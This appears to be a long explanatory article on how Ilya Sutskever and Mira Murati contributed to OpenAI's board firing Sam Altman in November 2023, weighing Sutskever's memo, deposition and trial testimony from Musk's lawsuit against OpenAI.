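# Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's roles in the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman

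## The firing, and how the inside story came out

OpenAI is the artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board of directors still governed both. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, and he had his job back by the following Tuesday night.

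Two senior people at OpenAI played a large part in the firing. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had sent some of the other directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not on the board but had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in the memo. Outsiders knew almost nothing of this at the time. The details emerged over the next two and a half years, largely through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over a different matter.

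### Who sat on the board

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair, worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors did not work there and held no equity. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat and no vote on who ran the company, though its contract required its approval for mergers and changes of corporate structure, as the technology news site GeekWire found in court filings.

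Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. With six seats filled, a majority meant four. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to support Altman's removal, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

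- **16 November (Thursday).** Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman. They told Murati that night, which gave her less than 24 hours to prepare.
- **17 November (Friday).** At noon Pacific time the board gave Altman the news and published its statement. In it, OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in its duties. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to stay on as an employee; he resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. Microsoft had 10 to 15 minutes' more notice than Altman.
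- **18 November (Saturday).** Altman was already on a call with the board by 7:42 in the morning, according to his text messages with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. By evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues.
- **19 November (Sunday).** The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
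- **20 November (Monday).** Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Fortune (2023) put the number at 700, and the count later reached 745 of about 770 employees. Sutskever signed too, while still a member of the board that the letter told to resign.
- **21 November (Tuesday).** Altman and Microsoft's leaders discussed by text message who should sit on a new board. OpenAI announced his return that night.

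The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director to keep a seat. In messages to the company, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Sutskever would leave the board. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped to keep working with him. Taylor promised an independent review.

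That review mattered because the directors' statement of 17 November had given no example of anything Altman had concealed or misstated. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out between December 2023 and March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately and acted within their discretion, but had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

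That last phrase leaves open whether the board had good grounds to dismiss Altman, since a board can have good grounds without being obliged to act. In the published summary, WilmerHale gave no opinion on whether Altman had misled anyone. OpenAI did not release the full findings (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check which of the 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews support which conclusion. The summary does not name Sutskever or Murati, and refers only to "management and governance issues" that someone had brought to the board's attention.

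### How the record grew

Journalists and former directors filled in some of the story first. Toner said publicly in May 2024 that two executives had come to the board with accounts of Altman's behavior and screenshots to support them. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published a long article by Keach Hagey on the events behind the firing. Such reporting can reveal that a document or a meeting existed, and it gave the lawyers material to work from. Musk's lawyers later marked Hagey's article as an exhibit and showed it to Sutskever, who said he was not familiar with it. But readers often cannot tell who spoke to the reporter, or whether that person saw the event or only heard about it. Toner spoke under her own name, but she was defending a decision she had helped to make.

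Musk's lawsuit changed what outsiders could see. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court on 5 August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit company because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. She did offer him a faster trial.

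Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, a stage called discovery. Musk used it to ask about the firing. He was not suing over the firing, so he needed a court to agree that it bore on his case. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents on the dismissal because they were "relevant" to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). OpenAI's lawyer relied on that ruling in the autumn, when she wanted to question Sutskever about the board and his lawyer objected.

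That exchange took place at Sutskever's deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and the testimony is recorded and transcribed. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, questioned Sutskever about his complaints against Altman. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked how much of this he had checked. The transcript became public about a month later. It was the first long public account of the firing given under oath by one of the four directors who had voted for it.

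Sworn testimony is better evidence of what a witness is willing to assert than of what happened, especially two years after the events. Sutskever answered many questions by saying he did not remember, and his lawyer told him not to answer some others. When he repeated what a colleague had told him, he was swearing only that he believed it.

The plain-text transcript that circulated online, which is the version most readers have seen, contains only excerpts. It jumps from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300. One of these breaks comes just after Molo asks why the board decided to resign and reinstate Altman, so the answer is missing. Sutskever may also have qualified or explained some of his statements in the missing pages.

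A much larger release followed in January 2026, when many exhibits became public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, including emails, text messages and depositions of Murati, Toner, McCauley and Nadella. That month Gonzalez Rogers also rejected a last attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a jury trial. The date of her decision, 15 January, is inferred from Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she considered the evidence unclear but allowed the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charity.

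The messages are the best evidence in the record on the points they cover, because people wrote them during the crisis, without a lawsuit in mind. They show how closely Microsoft was involved in choosing the new board. Altman asked Nadella whether he would accept a particular candidate, and Nadella replied "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another a "strong no". But the names of the rejected candidates are blacked out. Musk's lawyers also picked the exhibits to support his case, so messages that helped Altman were less likely to be included.

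Depositions are more useful when several witnesses describe the same event, as happened with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley both testified that nobody had told them about it in advance and that they found out from screenshots on social media. Altman maintained that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about the launch. The three largely agree on the lack of notice but disagree about whether it mattered. McCauley called it "extremely concerning". Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she took it as a sign that OpenAI's procedures were inadequate.

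The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and ran to three weeks of testimony. Trial testimony has an advantage over the earlier material because opposing lawyers can challenge witnesses in front of the jurors who must decide whether to believe them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's team brought up the firing to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. Molo told the jurors in closing that the defendants could not win unless they believed Altman. Eddy answered that no document and no other witness supported Musk. Both sides were arguing about Altman's honesty in general, and neither needed the jury to decide what had happened in November 2023.

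### A verdict about dates

Musk lost on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory. Fortune (2026) had explained before the trial that Gonzalez Rogers would decide the two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. Local News Matters reported that a further claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust, failed because it depended on the breach of trust claim.

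OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late because any harm to him had occurred before the legal cut-off dates. The American Bazaar gave those dates for the three counts as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. All three are more than a year before the board fired Altman, so the jurors could reach their verdict without forming a view of the firing or of Altman's truthfulness as chief executive.

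The jury also did not rule on Musk's own accusations. The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that the jury had answered only the questions about timing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, also reported that it had not reached the merits. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", but that finding concerned only the dates. The verdict is a clear win for OpenAI, but it does not settle whether what Sutskever wrote about Altman was true.

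Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Reports from late November 2026 still describe the May defeat as the outcome and mention no appeal ruling. One of them, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), also describes a separate upcoming trial in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market.

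Plaintiffs in the copyright suits against OpenAI have won access to depositions from the Oakland case, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions*. The depositions are those of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and a representative who testified on OpenAI's behalf.

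## Sutskever's memo to the board and the evidence behind it

Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman and a similar one about Brockman. Most of what outsiders know about the Altman memo comes from Sutskever's deposition, where lawyers for Musk and OpenAI read him passages from a copy marked Exhibit 19.

### How the memo came about

Sutskever testified that he told the independent directors what he thought of Altman's conduct before he wrote anything for them, and that they were concerned. After some discussion, one or all of them asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, whom he recalled asking something like whether he had screenshots. He could not remember when D'Angelo asked or his exact words.

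The directors were therefore asking for proof of an opinion they had already heard, rather than testing whether it was right. Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" and had tried to paint a picture "from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He could not remember whether Murati had supplied all the screenshots or only most of them.

On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. When Molo asked him what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination".

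Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because, he said, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Keeping the charges secret also meant that nobody could ask Altman for his side.

Sutskever told the jury much the same story on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) also reports that he collected evidence for about a year, which is hard to reconcile with his deposition. There he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had put the screenshots together when the directors asked. Reuters may have confused the time he spent considering the removal with the time he spent collecting evidence. If he did collect evidence for a year, he was building a case long before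 anyone asked for one.

### What Sutskever wrote and how he knew it

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, went through the memo and asked Sutskever who had told him each thing and whether he had checked it. She asked about Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer; Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined as its top lawyer; and Diane Yoon, who ran human resources. She also asked about Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both worked at OpenAI before helping to found its rival Anthropic.

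| Claim in the memo | Who told Sutskever | Where that person got it | Whether Sutskever checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behavior. **Unverified;** its co-founder Paul Graham has denied that it fired him. | Murati | A conversation with Lightcap | No. He did not speak to Lightcap. |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman. **Unverified;** Brockman has described leaving as his own decision. | Murati | Not stated | No. He did not ask Brockman. |
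| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion on safety review. | Murati | Her own dealings with both men | No. He did not speak to Kwon. |
| Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati. **Unverified.** | Murati | Presumably her own experience | No check mentioned |
| Altman neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's conditions, which included running all research and having Brockman fired. **Unverified.** | Not stated; the memo lists Sutskever among those affected | Not stated | No check mentioned; he said he lacked precise knowledge of the conditions. |
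| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. | Nobody; Sutskever was involved | Sutskever's own experience, at least of what Altman told him | Not asked |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback. | Murati supplied the screenshot of her review of Altman | Her own experience; the memo places Yoon in meetings between the two | No. He did not speak to Yoon. |

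The Y Combinator claim has the weakest support. Sutskever heard it only from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. He wrote in the memo that Altman had been "creating chaos" at Y Combinator and starting too many projects. Graham gave a different account in May 2024, saying publicly that he and his partners had wanted Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay.

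When Eddy asked why he had not checked the Stripe claim with Brockman, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". He gave the same explanation for not calling several other people.

Besides Murati's account, the memo included a page of text messages between Brockman and Altman, which Sutskever thought Murati had also supplied. Such messages are direct evidence of what the two men wrote, whoever passed them on, but weaker evidence of the context of the exchange, particularly when someone has selected a few to support a complaint.

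Sutskever's complaint about Dario Amodei's conditions concerned Altman's indecision. He told Eddy that, overall, he thought the conditions were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. A chief executive who leaves such a demand unresolved may well set colleagues against each other without lying to anyone.

The Pachocki episode should be the strongest in the memo, because Sutskever was part of it. Eddy asked Sutskever what the lying had consisted of, and he said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things. When she asked whether he had perceived that as lying, his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questioning was close to harassment, and Eddy moved on without an answer. Sutskever could testify to his own conversations with Altman, but unless he was present for Pachocki's, he would have needed Pachocki to tell him about them. Someone can also make conflicting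 promises because he changed his mind or wanted to please both people, without intending to deceive them.

Murati's testimony supported the general charges better than the memo had. In a recorded deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She was speaking on those points as someone who had worked for him, but her testimony does not support the Y Combinator and Stripe claims, which depend on what happened at other companies.

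### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

Later testimony added the most detail to the charge about Kwon. OpenAI had an internal group, the deployment safety board (DSB), that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever titled one section of the memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In it, he accused Altman of misreporting to Murati what Kwon thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4.

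Sutskever could vouch for very little of this when Eddy questioned him. All the screenshots in the section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and could not remember Kwon's title at the time. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had been for or against the review, although he had thought he knew Altman's position when he wrote the memo. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

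Murati could supply some of that knowledge. Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Murati testified that she checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No." Press accounts of this testimony do not name the model, but the people and the dispute match those in the memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo.

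With that answer, the charge no longer depends on Sutskever's trust in Murati. She heard Altman's version herself, checked it with Kwon, and testified under oath to what she found. But her testimony doesn't independently confirm the memo's account, because she was the source of that account. She also could not know what Kwon had told Altman when she was not there. Kwon might have given Altman a looser answer than he gave her, or Altman might have misunderstood him. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something wrong, but whether he knew it was wrong depends on what Kwon had told him, which only the two men can describe.

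Coverage of the trial has not included either man's account of that conversation or a specific reply from OpenAI, though either may exist in testimony that reporters did not write up. Eddy's questions suggest a possible defense, that GPT-4 Turbo did go through the DSB or that Altman favored the review, but a lawyer's questions are not evidence. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Her complaint was about whether she could rely on what he told her, and it did not depend on showing that the model was dangerous.

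A similar but separate dispute dates from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book. If that account is right, Altman twice overstated what a model had been cleared for, which would make an innocent mix-up over GPT-4 Turbo somewhat less likely.

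### Altman's answers in court

Altman took the stand the day after Sutskever. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo pressed him, he changed his answer to a plain yes, Futurism reported. Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said, "I have heard people say that." When asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

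Almost anyone could truthfully give that last answer. Molo wanted an impression of Altman's character, and such broad questions were unlikely to draw a reply about Kwon or Pachocki. In the reported exchanges, Altman defended his honesty but did not go through the memo's charges.

His lawyers later filed a brief complaining that Molo had paraded unsubstantiated material before the jury, according to Tech Brew. Applied to the memo, that complaint would be fair for the Y Combinator and Stripe claims, but much weaker against Murati's sworn account of her own dealings with Altman.

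OpenAI also could not cite WilmerHale's review in its defense. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She barred the defense from telling jurors that a prominent firm had independently investigated it, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The jurors therefore heard from Altman and his accusers but did not learn the conclusions of the only outside inquiry into the firing.

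### An unchecked dossier or a starting point

In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two OpenAI employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and listed a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He testified that he did not know whether anyone had followed up on the suggestions, and that he had not discussed doing so with the other directors. To his knowledge, no director spoke to Welinder. The other directors could have made inquiries without telling him, and they did talk to Murati directly.

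Eddy's questions suggested that Sutskever had not checked the memo's claims. He already wanted Altman gone when he wrote it, relied mostly on Murati, and included damaging stories about Altman's and Brockman's earlier careers without calling anyone to check them. He told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported, so she was hardly a neutral source.

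Sutskever's view of secondhand evidence supports a more generous reading of his memo. He told Eddy that such evidence can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation". A memo that collects complaints, attaches the messages behind them and names people to interview is a reasonable way to start an inquiry. On this view, the directors were at fault for treating the memo as the result of an investigation.

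Sutskever was one of the directors judging his own memo, and he cast the vote the others needed without finding out whether anyone had called the people he had named. He now says the process was "rushed" and blames the board's inexperience. Secrecy probably played a part too, because interviewing McGrew, Kwon or Yoon could have alerted Altman, which the disappearing email was meant to prevent.

How much the lack of checking matters depends on what the directors needed to establish. Courts are strict about secondhand accounts. Gonzalez Rogers kept The Wall Street Journal's article on the firing from the jury as hearsay, because no trial witness had written it, and she also excluded deposition testimony that merely quoted it. Directors can act on much less evidence, and can dismiss a chief executive simply because they no longer trust him. The reasons the former directors gave in court included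 Altman's "honesty" and his "resistance to board oversight", Bloomberg reported, and they could also draw on their own dealings with him. As proof of what Altman had done, however, the memo was incomplete when Sutskever sent it, and some of its claims still have no support except Murati's word.

### The Brockman memo

Sutskever testified that his lawyers still had a copy of the memo about Brockman. Molo said Musk's side had learned only that day that Sutskever's lawyers had it. Agnolucci replied that Musk's side had long known the memo existed and had never asked for it.

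Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with Musk. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), published on 18 October, quoted his reasoning that the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think they could obtain it until Sutskever testified. Hixson found the memo relevant and ordered Sutskever to hand it over. He also ordered a second deposition about Sutskever's financial stake in OpenAI, because Agnolucci had stopped Sutskever from stating the stake's value. Sutskever later told the jury it was worth about $7 billion.

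That MLex summary wrongly attributes the memo to Brockman. Sutskever testified that he drafted it himself, and two weeks later MLex correctly described it as a memo about Brockman.

*OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 October a magistrate judge refused, for now, to let Musk begin contempt proceedings against an OpenAI co-founder. Musk objected to limits on a second deposition and to conditions placed on "a key document". The co-founder and the document appear to be Sutskever and the Brockman memo. Two days later Gonzalez Rogers upheld Hixson's order, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025). She wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman, so the directors had Sutskever's complaints about both Altman and Brockman when they acted.

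An order to produce a document requires a party to give it to the other side's lawyers, who may have to keep it confidential. It is unclear whether either memo has since appeared in full. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) described the court's piece-by-piece release of trial exhibits, and the highlights in that article come from OpenAI's early years. The published excerpts of Sutskever's deposition touch on about a dozen of the Altman memo's 52 pages and quote nothing from the Brockman memo.

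## Sutskever's vote, reversal and account of the Anthropic talks

Sutskever wanted Altman removed long before he put anything in writing. In his deposition, he said that by November 2023 he had been considering it for "at least a year." When Eddy asked how long he had been planning it, he said "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible until the board changed.

### Waiting for a majority

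Eddy's question came from Hagey's March 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Sutskever was waiting for a moment when the "board dynamics" would allow Altman's replacement. Sutskever confirmed this and said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one after a series of departures, but could not remember who had left or why.

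The board's makeup supports his account. Before Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left, the board had nine members, so Sutskever and the three independent directors would have been one vote short of a majority. Hoffman was unlikely to provide the fifth vote. In October 2022 Altman defended him to Sutskever as someone who had supported OpenAI when nobody else would, according to messages in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). It is less clear how Zilis would have voted. She testified that she had objected when the board heard nothing in advance about ChatGPT. But after the firing she texted Altman that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026).

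Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. The two had not had much contact that year, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that criticized the launch of ChatGPT and credited Anthropic with avoiding hype by holding back its own chatbot. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he discussed with Altman whether she should leave. It is unclear whether he did so before or after he confided in her. Either way, it was odd behavior if he was trying to secure her vote, and it is consistent with his claim that he had not been planning Altman's removal all along.

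Altman then damaged his own position with the other directors. He tried to persuade them one by one that Toner should go, and when some of them compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented a colleague's opinion. That account comes from people familiar with the matter, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. McCauley later testified that she was the colleague. In the deposition excerpts that Heath published, she agreed that this was one of six incidents behind the firing. The others were:

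- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his claim that a safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements
- a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without a joint safety review, which he did not disclose
- the unannounced launch of ChatGPT
- his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety review

Only the GPT-4 Turbo claim matches a charge in the published parts of Sutskever's memo, and McCauley said she had seen screenshots of it. Sutskever started the process and supplied the fourth vote, but the independent directors had their own grievances.

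At trial, Sutskever said he had wanted Altman out because an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" was not "conducive to reach any grand goal", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. One such goal was safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks.

In an email to colleagues on the Sunday after the firing, Kevin Scott of Microsoft described something closer to a quarrel, with Sutskever and Altman clashing more and more over several matters. Internal Tech Emails published the message in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Scott was passing on Microsoft's "best understanding" from outside OpenAI, so his email is weak evidence of what drove Sutskever. But the two explanations are compatible, since Sutskever complained in the memo of harm to his own position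 as well as to other people's.

Other trial coverage gives little support to the Reuters headline that Sutskever spent a year gathering proof. Wang, in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), wrote that Sutskever had been concerned for about a year, and a CNN report on the same page said he had gathered evidence for "months". None of these reports, including Reuters's, quotes him as saying he collected proof for a year.

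### Why he changed sides

Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react to Altman's firing. Hagey wrote that their reaction "astounded" him because he had expected them to cheer. Under oath, he did not dispute that he was astounded, but he said that he had not expected them to cheer or "to feel strongly either way". He also said that he had never spoken to Hagey and did not know who had, so her account of his thinking must have come from someone else.

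Sutskever told the jury that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and at first did not know that Microsoft was preparing to take in OpenAI's staff. At a meeting, OpenAI's executives warned him and the other directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and argued that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever said Toner answered that it would be consistent, and put it "even more directly than that".

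Toner does not deny the remark. The Wall Street Journal quoted her as saying, "That would actually be consistent with the mission". She told the paper that she was responding to an OpenAI lawyer's claim that the directors would breach their legal duties if they did not resign at once and the company fell apart. She took this as an "intimidation tactic". She said her point was that the nonprofit existed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which does not by definition require OpenAI to survive. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

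Her view has some support in OpenAI's charter, under which the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build beneficial AGI. Sutskever also accepted that destroying the company could serve the mission in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but he said it "definitely" would not at that moment.

When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had withdrawn his support for the firing, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Heath published this answer, which is missing from the transcript most readers have seen. On Monday 20 November, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his "participation in the board's actions" and signed the employee letter. He later voted to reinstate Altman. On Wednesday he wrote, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am" (Fortune, 2023).

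His fear was reasonable. Murati, who also wanted Altman back, testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But the danger came largely from the people warning about it, because they and their colleagues could cause the collapse by leaving. By signing the letter, Sutskever added to the pressure on the directors he had voted with three days earlier.

He gave the same explanation at trial, saying he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Reporters disagree about what he meant by his most quoted line, "I didn't want it to be destroyed". Wang connected it with Sutskever's reasons for removing Altman, while WIRED quoted it after "I felt like I put my life into it" and presented it as expressing his attachment to OpenAI. The deposition answer is better evidence about the reversal because the question was specifically about that.

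### Regret without a retraction

Sutskever said he regretted his own part in the firing, not just the outcome. But he has not publicly withdrawn his charges against Altman. He confirmed to the jury that Altman's conduct had included undermining executives and setting them against one another, and he still defended his reason for wanting a change. CNN's report that he regretted the decision and WIRED's headline that he stood by his role can both be right, because he regretted taking part in a firing that nearly broke the company but still believed what he had written about Altman.

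He criticized the board mostly for how it handled the firing. At trial he repeated his complaints about its haste and inexperience, and added that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Press accounts do not explain what the advice was or who gave it. Nadella, testifying the same day, called the firing "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the board's allegation that Altman lacked candor. Sutskever had voted for the firing and Nadella had worked to protect Microsoft's investment, so their agreement is some evidence that the board handled it poorly.

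Sutskever's criticism is also convenient for him. He described the board's inexperience as an outside observer might, but he was one of the four directors who fired Altman. By his own account, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which was enough time to ask how employees and investors would react.

Sutskever also told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing among such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for anyone saintly to reach that position. These remarks suggest that he has less hope than he once had of solving the problem by replacing one chief executive with another, though they do not clear Altman of anything.

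### His financial interest

Sutskever had a large financial stake in OpenAI both when he changed sides and when he testified. He told the jury it was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) ranked him among the largest individual shareholders, though Brockman's shares are worth about $30 billion.

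The only public estimate of the value of Sutskever's vested stake at the time of the firing is $4 billion, which Heath inferred from a text by Lightcap. While Microsoft was discussing hiring OpenAI's staff, Lightcap wrote that buying out the employees' shares would cost $29 billion with Sutskever's stake and $25 billion without it.

Sutskever therefore stood to lose a fortune if OpenAI collapsed. Molo asked him whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had worried about losing his equity, and he replied, "I was not concerned." His answer covers only that Saturday, two days before he changed sides. No published message contradicts it, and his explanation that he cared about OpenAI's survival is plausible even without a financial motive. But saving the company also saved his shares, so his reversal alone doesn't show which mattered more to him.

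He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He had received no bills and said, "I don't know who else it would be." Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and executives. Sutskever testified that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone there.

Musk's team asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake, which would have let them ask him leading questions even though they had called him. She refused, but gave both sides extra leeway because of his "unique position", WIRED reported. Sutskever had reasons not to favor either side completely. He now runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's lawyer said he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing.

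Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, Bloomberg reported. That could have reduced the value of Sutskever's shares. Sutskever's criticisms of Altman are somewhat more believable because he repeated them in testimony that helped the side threatening his own investment. His testimony that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit deserves more caution, because it helped protect his stake.

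### The weekend call with Anthropic

In the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever said that Anthropic had offered to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". He first said this happened on Saturday 18 November, then said it might have been Sunday, but ruled out Monday.

Sutskever had learned of the proposal from Toner on a call with the other directors. He was also on a later call with Anthropic's leaders, and remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person taking part. He said they were excited about the idea but raised practical challenges.

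Sutskever was "very unhappy about" the proposed merger. Asked why, he said only that he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic. His opposition is consistent with his view that Altman should have rejected Dario Amodei's earlier conditions outright. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive" and Toner as the most supportive, though he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger. The talks ended very soon after they began, because Anthropic raised obstacles that he could not name.

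At trial, Sutskever confirmed that the directors had met with Anthropic about a merger and said, more mildly, that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

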